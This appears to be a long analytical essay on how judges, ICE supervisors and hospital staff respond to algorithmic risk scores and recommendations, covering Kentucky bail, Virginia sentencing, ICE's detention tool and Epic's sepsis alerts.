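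The legislature wanted to shrink the jail population, so it set a cutoff that recommended waiving money bail far more often than judges had been doing. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that 90% of cases fell into the low or moderate bands, whereas judges had been waiving money bail in only 32%. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14, and the model's predictions were equally compatible with either cutoff.

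Small differences in the officer's work could also move a defendant into the high-risk category. For example, a defendant with a pending case, a previous misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse would score 11. To confirm the defendant's address, the officer had to reach at least five people through the defendant's phone. If too few answered, the score rose to 13. If the officer also failed to verify a job or another means of support, the score rose to 14, which made the defendant high risk. After June 2011, the judge would then receive no recommendation to release the defendant.

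Pretrial officers in some places also override the scores they produce. Riley's fieldwork, which included 74 interviews in eight jurisdictions, covered how these officers produce scores and how they override them. These overrides happen before the judge decides, so a court that counts only how often judges depart from recommendations will miss them. Other front-line staff have resisted scores by dragging their feet and obscuring the data.

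### More lenient bail, but nearly as many people in jail

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) was the first evaluation of the Kentucky law and used data on more than a million criminal cases. She found that judges changed how they set bail, but that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. The changes then faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crimes by defendants awaiting trial both increased. After accounting for differences in regional trends, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

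Lenient bail decisions can rise much more than jail numbers fall, because many defendants who receive money bail pay it. Suppose half of those who avoided money bail under the new law would have paid it. A 13-point rise in lenient decisions would then keep only an extra 6.5% of defendants out of jail. Kentucky judges could also reconsider bail if a defendant had not paid after 24 hours, so some defendants given a lenient first decision might otherwise have been released a day later.

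In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared Kentucky with Virginia, where courts use scores in sentencing. Both states had hoped to jail fewer low-risk people, but on average the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration in either state. Some judges followed the recommendations closely and others hardly at all, so two defendants with the same score could face very different thresholds depending on who heard the case.

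Kentucky saw a larger effect when it took the decision away from judges. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025), Albright studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. It cut the hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. These defendants faced less serious charges than many of those whose cases reached a judge, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, an automatic rule prevents the return to old habits that occurred when Kentucky's judges made the decisions.

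### Separating the recommendation from the score

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so a change in judges' decisions could come from either. Kentucky's judges already had access to the bands before the recommendation was introduced. Albright used this to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone, with about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Officers calculated the score the same way throughout. The sample leaves out offences for which the new law required police to issue a citation rather than arrest people, because the mix of those cases changed at the same time.

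One comparison used high-risk cases as a control group because the law made no recommendation for them. Before the law, judges waived money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. After the law, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk cases, an increase of roughly half. It rose at every risk score from 0 to 13.

Albright also made a narrower comparison, between defendants just on either side of a line. A defendant with 13 points is very similar to one with 14, but only the first received the recommendation. The judge also heard "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second, and previous felony convictions were more common just above the line. Because these differences also existed before the law, Albright measured how much more often judges waived money bail just below each line than just above it, before and after June 2011. The change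 at the upper line should mostly reflect the recommendation.

| Line between bands | Gap before the law (points) | Gap after the law (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (only moderate gets the recommendation) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (both get the recommendation) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants with 14 points, so an increase of 6.2 points is about 40%.

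There is a complication. The law also made discussion of the bands mandatory, and some judges may not have heard them before. Part of the 6.2 points could come from judges newly learning that a defendant was "moderate" rather than "high". Albright uses the lower line to estimate how large this part could be. Let $R$ be the effect of the recommendation, $L$ the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", $F$ the effect of the difference in felony records, and $\omega$ the share of cases in which judges already used the bands. Then

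$$\text{gap after} = R + L + F = 12.7, \qquad \text{gap before} = \omega L + F = 6.5,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives $R = 6.2 - (1-\omega)L$. At the lower line, the recommendation is the same on both sides, so the gap reflects only the bands. The ratio of the two gaps there, 7.9 to 9.9, puts $\omega$ at about 0.80. If $F$ is not negative, $L$ can be at most $6.5/0.80$, or 8.1 points. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% in lenient decisions for defendants near the line.

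The lower figure depends heavily on the estimate of 80%, which is based on less than three months of data from before the law and on a 2-point change that was not statistically significant. The same equations give a lower bound of about 1.9 points if judges used the bands in 60% of cases, and zero if they used them in about 51%. The range of 30–40% is therefore less precise than it looks.

Albright's other check, which does not depend on that estimate, uses misdemeanour cases in which the defendant scored zero, with no pending case, no missed court date and no previous conviction. Any judge could tell that these defendants were low risk without hearing the band from the officer, so judges probably learned nothing new from the word "low". Before the law, judges waived money bail for 66% of these defendants, and the recommendation coincided with a rise of about 15 percentage points.

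### Whether the recommendation informs judges or protects them

Albright argues that a recommendation changes what an error costs the judge. In the model, the judge's costs are entirely reputational. Let $p$ be the probability that a defendant misbehaves if released without money bail, and $C_M$ the cost to the judge when that happens. Let $q$ be the probability that a defendant given money bail stays in jail, and $C_D$ the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge demands money when

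$$p\,C_M > q\,C_D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{q\,C_D}{C_M}.$$

Suppose half of defendants cannot pay bail, and a failed release is five times as bad for the judge as a detention. The judge will require money bail from anyone whose risk is above 10%. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, so the judge can cite the statute when a released defendant commits a crime. If that makes a failed release half as bad for the judge, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge releases more people, even though the defendants are no safer and the judge has learned nothing new about them.

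Kentucky judges changed their decisions, which counts against one version of the rival explanation that recommendations inform judges about risk. Under that explanation, Albright's model predicts no change, because a judge who already knew that a defendant was low or moderate risk would learn nothing more from advice based on the same band.

Judges could instead have taken the law as a sign that moderate-risk defendants caused less trouble than the word "moderate" suggests. This would have been a reasonable inference, because the bands showed only that these defendants were riskier than low-risk ones, not how often either group misbehaved. Given the result for misdemeanour defendants with zero points, this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could account for some of the change near the upper line.

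A judge may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to blame, such as a belief that courts ought to follow the legislature's policy, or because agreeing with the officer is slightly easier than stating a reason for disagreeing. Albright's data cannot separate these motives from fear of criticism, and the paper's wording has become more cautious. In the abstract of the March 2024 version, Albright put the effect at 50% and attributed it to "reputational cover". In the April 2025 version, Albright put it at 30–40% and referred to lower liability. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's page for the paper mentions only changes in "the cost of certain decisions", which is the reading that the data best support.

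Neither explanation accounts well for Stevenson's finding that the effects faded. A judge who had learned that moderate-risk defendants were fairly safe would have no reason to forget it, and the statute still provided legal cover. Perhaps judges made an effort to comply when the law was new and gradually stopped. They may also have learned from experience, since missed court dates and new crimes increased.

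Elections offer a better test of whether fear of blame affects judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. The tool's advice was no more informative before an election than after it, so learning about risk cannot easily explain the pattern. Misconduct by defendants also changed little, which suggests that closer attention from voters did not make the judges better at using the tool.

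This result is evidence that fear of blame influences judges' decisions, but not necessarily that the score does. A judge who became tougher on all dangerous-looking defendants before an election would also follow more recommendations to detain them. Judges may have used the score to identify which releases would be hardest to defend, or they may have reached the same view from the defendants' criminal records.

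Judges became more lenient when the Kentucky law led them to follow recommendations to release, and harsher when an upcoming election led them to follow recommendations to detain. An organisation that attaches a default action to a score may therefore move its staff's threshold up or down, depending on which action it chooses. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment, an argument they could not have made without a score.

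### Virginia's quota for keeping people out of prison

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free some prison beds, the legislature set a goal of diverting 25% of non-violent offenders from prison or jail, and it told a new sentencing commission to choose them with a risk score. The commission built the score from the records of 1,500 offenders to predict a new felony conviction within three years. It set the cut-off so that the 25% with the lowest scores would qualify for diversion, and introduced the tool statewide in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) evaluated the tool in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

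The cut-off therefore came from a quota, and the same method would still have picked out 25% of offenders if every offender in the state had been half as dangerous. The commission also did not need to decide how many extra crimes would justify keeping one more person in prison. The commission raised the cut-off by three points in 2004, but the change affected too few people for Stevenson and Doleac to measure its effects.

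The recommendation reached the judge as a ticked box on the cover sheet of the sentencing papers, just below the range of sentences in the state's guidelines. Judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. But diversion only added to the range of acceptable sentences. The normal prison sentence still complied with the guidelines, so a judge could ignore the tick without explanation. Allegheny County, by contrast, requires supervisors to explain in writing why they override its high-risk default.

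The recommendations influenced Virginia's judges somewhat. Offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges overrode 57% of the recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it. People with low scores spent less time behind bars and people with high scores spent more, so the total stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time, as Kentucky judges had.

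Many of these overrides reflected a disagreement about goals. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with young offenders because they consider them less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the systematic pattern of overrides suggests judges had other objectives.

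A judge who overrides a high score because the defendant is 19 may still agree that the defendant is likely to reoffend. An evaluation that counts only reoffending will record the override as a mistake if the defendant commits another crime. Overrides are therefore harder to evaluate in courts than in Allegheny County, where staff and the tool's designers were trying to protect the same children. Most judges do badly when researchers assess their bail decisions by prediction alone. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that only a small fraction of judges in one American city outperformed the algorithm between 2016 and 2020.

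Overrides can also introduce disparities, though they sometimes reduce them. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, but the gap between Black and white defendants grew in the courts that responded most strongly to the low-risk label. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. In Allegheny County, staff discretion reduced the gap that the tool alone would have produced.

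Virginia had a separate score for people convicted of sex offences. The legislature and commission wanted longer sentences for dangerous offenders, so a high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, while a low score left it unchanged. Sentences for high scorers got longer, but to the researchers' surprise, sentences for people convicted of rape fell overall because judges became more lenient with low scorers.

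Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score may have protected judges from political blame. In interviews, many Virginia judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. A low score gave judges a second opinion to cite if the case went wrong. The scores may also have convinced judges that most sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but the researchers find this explanation less satisfying because the tool only ranked offenders and provided no probabilities. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but the result is a warning that when a tool is introduced to make decisions stricter, the cases it doesn't flag may start to look officially safe.

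### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their score

For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials about Pennsylvania's sentencing tool and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain why they ignored it, and points to the way the state designed and distributed the tool. The judges' response also suggests that scores do not reliably protect them from blame, since judges should welcome scores that did.

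The Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission spent years revising the tool in response to opposition from the public and from inside the legal system. The final version did not recommend sentences, but advised judges to get more information about defendants with unusually low or high risk, typically from a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background. Counties already differed in how often their judges ordered these reports, so the advice was redundant in courts that ordered one in nearly every serious case and meant unfamiliar work for courts that rarely did. The state also did a poor job of informing judges about the tool.

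The revisions removed much of what critics feared about the tool, along with most of the reasons to use it. They probably also left judges unable to use it to defend their decisions. A judge who has released someone can cite a recommendation to release, but a recommendation to read another report does not justify any particular sentence. Pruss did not test this idea in her interviews. Her own explanation, that the score reached judges late or not at all and added little when it did arrive, is enough to account for their neglect of the tool.

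Judges can also disregard much more direct advice. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* cites a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial agency's recommendations to release defendants as much as 66% of the time. The court was considering a challenge to the county's bail system, which it and a higher court found unconstitutional. A recommendation to release does little to protect defendants where judges expect more trouble from releasing them than from detaining them, and where few people object when judges ignore the advice.

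All these judges could follow, ignore or cite the tool, but they could not change its questions or cut-offs. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, by contrast, rewrote its own score.

### What judges say about cover

Court records don't show why judges decided as they did. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four courts about pretrial hearings. The judges used scores selectively, citing them when they helped to justify a decision. This supports the idea that judges value a score partly as a justification they can cite. It also suggests how a tool could appear influential in the written record without changing any decisions. A judge who has already decided to detain a defendant can cite a high score, and a judge who has already decided on release can leave the same score unmentioned.

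Kentucky's figures show that the recommendation changed judges' decisions, at least for a time, rather than only justifying what they would have done anyway. The share of lenient decisions rose sharply for defendants covered by the recommendation and hardly moved for those just above the cutoff. Esthappan's interviews make it more plausible that protection from criticism was one of the reasons, although the judges interviewed were not the ones in Albright's data.

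Interviews may understate how common fear of blame is, because few judges would want to tell a researcher that they jailed someone to protect their own career. Conversely, judges who dislike a law may exaggerate how much it constrained them, as some New York judges may have done when they said in court that they were releasing people only because the law required it. Albright treats such remarks as anecdotal support for the idea of cover. They show that judges try to pass the blame on, but not that voters accept the excuse or that the judges would have decided otherwise without that excuse.

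A direct test would give judges a score and a recommendation in every case and vary only whether the public could find out the recommendation. If judges followed public recommendations more often than private ones, neither better information nor the effort of giving a reason could explain the difference. None of the courts in these studies ran such a test.

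## The immigration detention score used by ICE

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it wants to deport and holds many of them while their cases proceed. This detention is civil, and the Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to stop people from fleeing or endangering others, but not as a punishment. Since January 2013, ICE offices across the country have used an automated score, the Risk Classification Assessment, to help decide whom to hold. ICE controls the score's questions, points and cut-offs, and over four years it changed all of them.

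The idea came from Dora Schriro, a former head of Arizona's prisons. In a 2009 report for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, Schriro recommended a risk tool so that ICE could hold high-risk people and release more of the others. ICE did not publish the rules of the tool it built. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs them from more than 1,700 pages of documents obtained through over six years of records requests and litigation.

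### From points to a recommendation

An ICE officer runs the tool soon after an arrest. It records any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or serious illness, and checks whether the law requires detention. It then produces one score for danger to the public and another for flight risk.

The danger score comes mostly from criminal records. In the first version, a total of 4 or less meant low danger, and 12 or more meant high. The offence that led to the arrest added 2 points if it was minor and 7 if it was as serious as homicide. A charge of drink-driving or domestic violence also added 7, even without a conviction. But when the tool set a security level for people in detention, it counted the same charges as minor offences. Evans and Koulish reasonably take this as a sign that the 7 points reflected ICE's enforcement priorities, because an offence should be equally dangerous in both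 calculations.

The officer interviews the person to assess flight risk. The first version of the score added points for signs that someone might abscond and subtracted points for ties to the community. A person with a child who was a US citizen (−2), a lawyer (−1), a home shared with close family (−1) and six months at the same address (−1) scored −5, just enough to count as low risk.

The two risk levels together determined the recommendation. "Bond" in the table works like money bail. Someone held without bond had to ask an immigration judge for release, which often took weeks. The table leaves out people with special vulnerabilities and those covered by mandatory-detention rules.

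| Danger / flight risk | July 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low / medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low / high | Bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium / low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium / medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | No bond |
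| Medium / high | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High / low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High / medium | Bond | No bond | No bond |
| High / high | Bond | No bond | No bond |

A supervisor made the final decision in every case and had to explain in writing any override of the tool's recommendation. When the tool left the decision to the supervisor, there was no recommendation to override.

### How the rules changed

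In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of the tool's recommendations. The most common reason was expedited removal, in which officers can deport someone without a hearing. The tool recommended bond for these people and supervisors refused it. By August, ICE had changed the tool to recommend detention without bond for everyone in expedited removal.

The second most common reason was drink-driving. Supervisors refused the recommended bond in about 30% of drink-driving cases. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with such a record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. According to Evans and Koulish, the tool's designers planned to check the scoring of these cases against ICE policy and change it if necessary. They could instead have asked whether the stricter offices were right.

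In January 2014, ICE announced a broader revision in a memo to field offices. It said it wanted the tool to match its priorities and the decisions its staff were already making, and it expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". ICE lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 to 3 and the minimum score for high danger from 12 to 9. Drug possession rose from 2 points to 4, so one recent conviction now made a person a medium danger. But burglary and petty theft added fewer points than before, family ties counted for more, and the tool recommended release for more people without criminal records.

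Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the risk factors and the revisions, but the documents they received contained none. Nothing in the documents suggests that ICE had checked whether people it released later committed crimes or missed hearings.

The February 2015 version followed President Obama's new enforcement priorities, which included recent arrivals and people with serious convictions. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 flight points, and 9 were enough for a high-risk rating. The new version dropped the deduction for having a lawyer and the points for having absconded before. If the person who scored −5 in the first version had entered in mid-2014, they would now score 11. The score was still labelled "flight risk", but it now measured something closer to recent arrival. This version also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

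In June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the recommendation to release.

Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, analysed 454,891 decisions made under the first three versions. The first row below shows how many people the table of recommendations would have assigned to detention without bond, calculated from the paper's counts of people at each risk level. The other rows show what supervisors decided.

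| | July 2012 to December 2013 | January 2014 to February 2015 | February 2015 to October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond, by risk levels alone | 0% | 28% | 64% |
| Held without bond | 73% | 78% | 92% |
| Held with bond | 16% | 14% | 3% |
| Released | 10% | 8% | 6% |

The tool's recommendations changed much more than the supervisors' decisions, because supervisors had been refusing bond to most people from the start. The first row understates how often the tool recommended no bond, since the mandatory-detention rules applied regardless of risk level. In February 2013, for example, it recommended no bond for 47% of people. The mix of cases also changed as ICE concentrated on people with criminal records.

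Koulish and Evans's totals imply 38% and 42% for the second and third versions, but the table has 28% and 64%. Their totals match their counts only if the danger and flight scales are swapped, which looks like a mistake. With the correction, more of the detention without bond is due to the 2015 tool and less to supervisors' discretion.

### How an override becomes a rule

Suppose the tool recommends bond for 1,000 people with drink-driving charges, and supervisors override it to refuse bond to 300 of them, a rate of 30%. The designers treat these overrides as errors in the tool and change the recommendation to no bond for all 1,000. The other 700 would have received bond before the change, but now need an override to get it.

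If supervisors still granted bond to all 700, the override rate would rise to 70%. But people tend to go along with a default. If supervisors grant bond to only 100, the override rate falls to 10%, and the number of people refused bond triples from 300 to 900. Recorded agreement between supervisors and the tool is then much higher, but most of that agreement comes from supervisors changing their decisions to match the tool.

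The designers could also have left these cases to the supervisor. The supervisor would have refused bond to the same 300 people, and the override rate would have been zero. ICE left the decision to supervisors for many people with special vulnerabilities. From 2012 to 2016, supervisors detained 57% of the vulnerable people whom the law did not require them to hold, and many of these decisions involved no override.

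The 2017 revision is the clearest real example. Koulish and Evans found that in February 2017, shortly after Trump took office, supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for people rated low danger. By May the rate was almost 40%. The tool had not changed, but the new administration wanted ICE to arrest people regardless of risk. Supervisors were rejecting recommendations to release them. In June ICE removed the release recommendations, and the override rate dropped sharply.

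Supervisors could still release people by overriding the tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* uses the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect and finds that releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The starting figure is higher than the 6% in Koulish and Evans's last period, so the two studies should not be read as one series. Some supervisors probably took the change as an instruction from headquarters, so the fall may reflect obedience as well as a tendency to accept the default.

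### The government's account and the New York lawsuit

An ICE spokesman confirmed in 2018 that the agency had removed the release recommendation and said that staff could override the tool, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Daily Dot. ICE also said that the tool could still make recommendations about bond. But documents that Evans and Koulish obtained and records that The Intercept cites show that the bond option had disappeared in 2015. Evans and Koulish's detailed rules run only to 2016, so ICE may have restored it later.

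The spokesman's point about overrides is correct, but it leaves out that before June 2017, a supervisor had to justify in writing any decision to detain someone whom the tool recommended releasing. The tool then stopped recommending release, so supervisors no longer had to write these justifications.

In early 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and the Bronx Defenders, a legal-aid organisation, brought the class action *Velesaca v. Decker* against ICE. They alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted a "No-Release Policy" and used the altered tool to help carry it out. The technology site Input reported that, according to the suit, ICE had at first released 47% of the immigrants it assessed, but only 3% between June 2017 and September 2019.

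The 47% is far above the national release rate of about 10% under the first version. New York may have been more lenient, or the figure may cover only people with low scores. Koulish and Evans's data from the New York office suggest a similar drop in releases. Among people rated low for both danger and flight risk, the office held 40% without bond in 2013, about 35% in 2014, and all of them by 2018.

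The NYCLU says the tool now recommends detention for everyone. That may overstate the change, because the tool could previously also refer cases to a supervisor, and the study of the 2017 revision describes only the removal of the release option.

### What an override rate leaves out

ICE judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it, but that rate also changed when the tool stayed the same. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) reports that staff disagreement with one version fell from 30% to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 presidential election. Disagreement with a later version rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. Staff also disagreed more often on Thursdays and less often on Fridays.

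Staff disagreed with the tool more often when it rated someone low risk than when it rated someone high risk. Koulish and Calvo call this a punitive bias and connect it with officers' politics, noting that their union endorsed Trump in 2016. Fear of being blamed for a bad release, a risk bail judges also face, could produce the same pattern, and the two motives can't be distinguished from the override data. A designer who treats every override as a correction builds the officers' motive into the tool, whichever it is.

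A count of overrides does not separate objections to the policy from corrections, such as those made when screeners in Allegheny County caught scores that were too low. It also misses mistakes that nobody notices. Evans and Koulish found that ICE's tool wrongly listed violating a protection order among the grounds for mandatory detention, an error that may have affected thousands of people. A supervisor who believed the law required detention had no reason to override. Detainees could not easily object either, because ICE did not show its assessments to them, their lawyers or immigration judges.

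Despite the falling override rate, an outside inspection by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) called the tool time-consuming and "not effective in determining which aliens to release or under what conditions". ICE accepted all five recommendations in the February 2015 report.

ICE was still using the tool when the inspector general reported on it again in June 2024. According to HSToday's summary, ICE had released only 3% of the people the tool recommended detaining. That override rate excludes the 33% of detained people for whom ICE had not run the assessment.

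To find out whether the tool had improved, ICE would have to track the people it released and compare their scores with whether they missed hearings or committed crimes. As its policy becomes stricter, ICE releases fewer people it can track and is less able to discover that it is holding people unnecessarily. Immigration judges partly make up for this, because since 2001 they have granted bond in nearly half of the hearings where detainees asked for it. ICE could check what happened to the people who paid and left, many of whom its supervisors had decided to hold.

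## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make a patient's organs fail. Doctors treat it with fluids and antibiotics, and early treatment saves lives, but the first signs look like those of many other illnesses. Hundreds of American hospitals therefore run software that scores every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. A false positive takes a nurse or doctor away from other patients, and a false negative can let someone die of a treatable condition.

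Unlike ICE, which wrote the rules of its own tool, a hospital often buys its sepsis model from a software company. The setting the hospital controls most directly is the cut-off, and the effect of that cut-off can change a great deal even when the number stays the same.

### What the score predicts

The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most widely used sepsis alert products. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. The first version is a regression model that uses vital signs, laboratory results and other information in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospitals, explains that the score reflects the percentage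 chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours.

Each hospital decides which score triggers an alert (MedCity News, 2021). Michigan chose 6 for its inpatients, and Singh said many other institutions used 5 or 6. If the score were a true probability, Elkan's rule would make 6% the right cut-off when a missed case is about 16 times as harmful as a needless alert. Someone who thought a missed case was 50 times as harmful would choose 2%.

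*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals choose an alert cut-off for the second version of Epic's sepsis model, whose scores are not probabilities. Epic recommends a cut-off of 25 for a first evaluation. The hospital can run the model silently, so that staff see no alerts, and check the scores against which patients later had sepsis. It then picks its own cut-off.

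### The 2021 test at Michigan

Singh, Andrew Wong and others at Michigan published the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021, using about 38,500 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic's documentation and earlier studies with other health systems had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

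At a cut-off score of 6, Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that staff would have needed 109 assessments per case if they reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

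Most of the correct alerts would also have come too late to give doctors new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model caught, 660 received antibiotics on time without its help. Doctors had been slow to treat the other 183, who amount to one patient for every 38 hospital stays the model flagged.

Those 183 were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, not 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, as news coverage often said. Healthcare Innovation notes that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, so roughly 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about 21% of the patients whom doctors were slow to treat. That is better than the headlines suggested, but still poor for a tool meant to find those patients.

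Singh attributed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to how Epic defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, much as Allegheny County's tool predicts when officials will remove a child. Version 1 even used antibiotics as an input. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when Michigan researchers later gave the model only data from before any treatment or medical test, it did no better than chance.

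### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic said the researchers had chosen a low cut-off. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a cut-off of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while attending physicians and ward nurses need a higher one with fewer false positives. It said each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user.

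That advice is sound for false alerts, but it does not answer the rest of the criticism. Raising the cut-off can only lower recall, which was already 33%, and it does not change the AUC, which covers every cut-off. Epic made a stronger point about the 183 patients, saying the model would probably have identified them in real use. If finding one of them is worth more than 37 fruitless assessments, the alerts were worth having, as long as staff kept responding to them.

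Some evidence also suggests that the alerts help patients. A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that Epic's model led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without increasing harmful interventions, according to Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. These results can be consistent with Michigan's. The MetroHealth alerts also went to pharmacists, so even an alert that merely repeated a doctor's suspicion could have helped patients get antibiotics sooner.

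Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 in the same health systems. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

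To compare the four systems, the researchers worked out the cut-off at which each would catch 60% of its cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off needed for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision, counting each visit once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

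If all four adopted Oregon's cut-off of 29, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases and the other two would catch more. All four had already tuned the model to their own patients, but this had not put their scores on a common scale. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of version 1, which found that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

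The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began before a reliable score was available. With those cases included, a cut-off of 14 would catch about 42% of Michigan's cases.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to stop responding to alerts because so many are false or contain no new information. It predates AI. A doctor at Saint Louis University Hospital told Aquino that an older rule-based sepsis alert "fired all the time" and that "everybody got pop-up fatigue".

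Staff with alert fatigue need more evidence before they act, even though the alerts keep coming at the same rate. Suppose busy nurses at Michigan had checked only half of version 1's alerts, chosen at random. The share of sepsis cases found through the tool would have fallen from 33% to about 17%, while the model's measured accuracy would have stayed the same. In practice, nurses would probably check the patients who already looked ill, for whom an alert adds least. Psychologists have studied a related problem in experiments where people search for rare targets.

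Validation studies usually count false alerts, which measures the burden on staff but not how staff respond to it. The measured burden also depends on the method of counting. In Tuttle and colleagues' data from three hospitals near Boston, version 2 at a cut-off of 25 produced 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted each patient's stay once, and 24 when they assessed the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would encounter them. With hourly assessment, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

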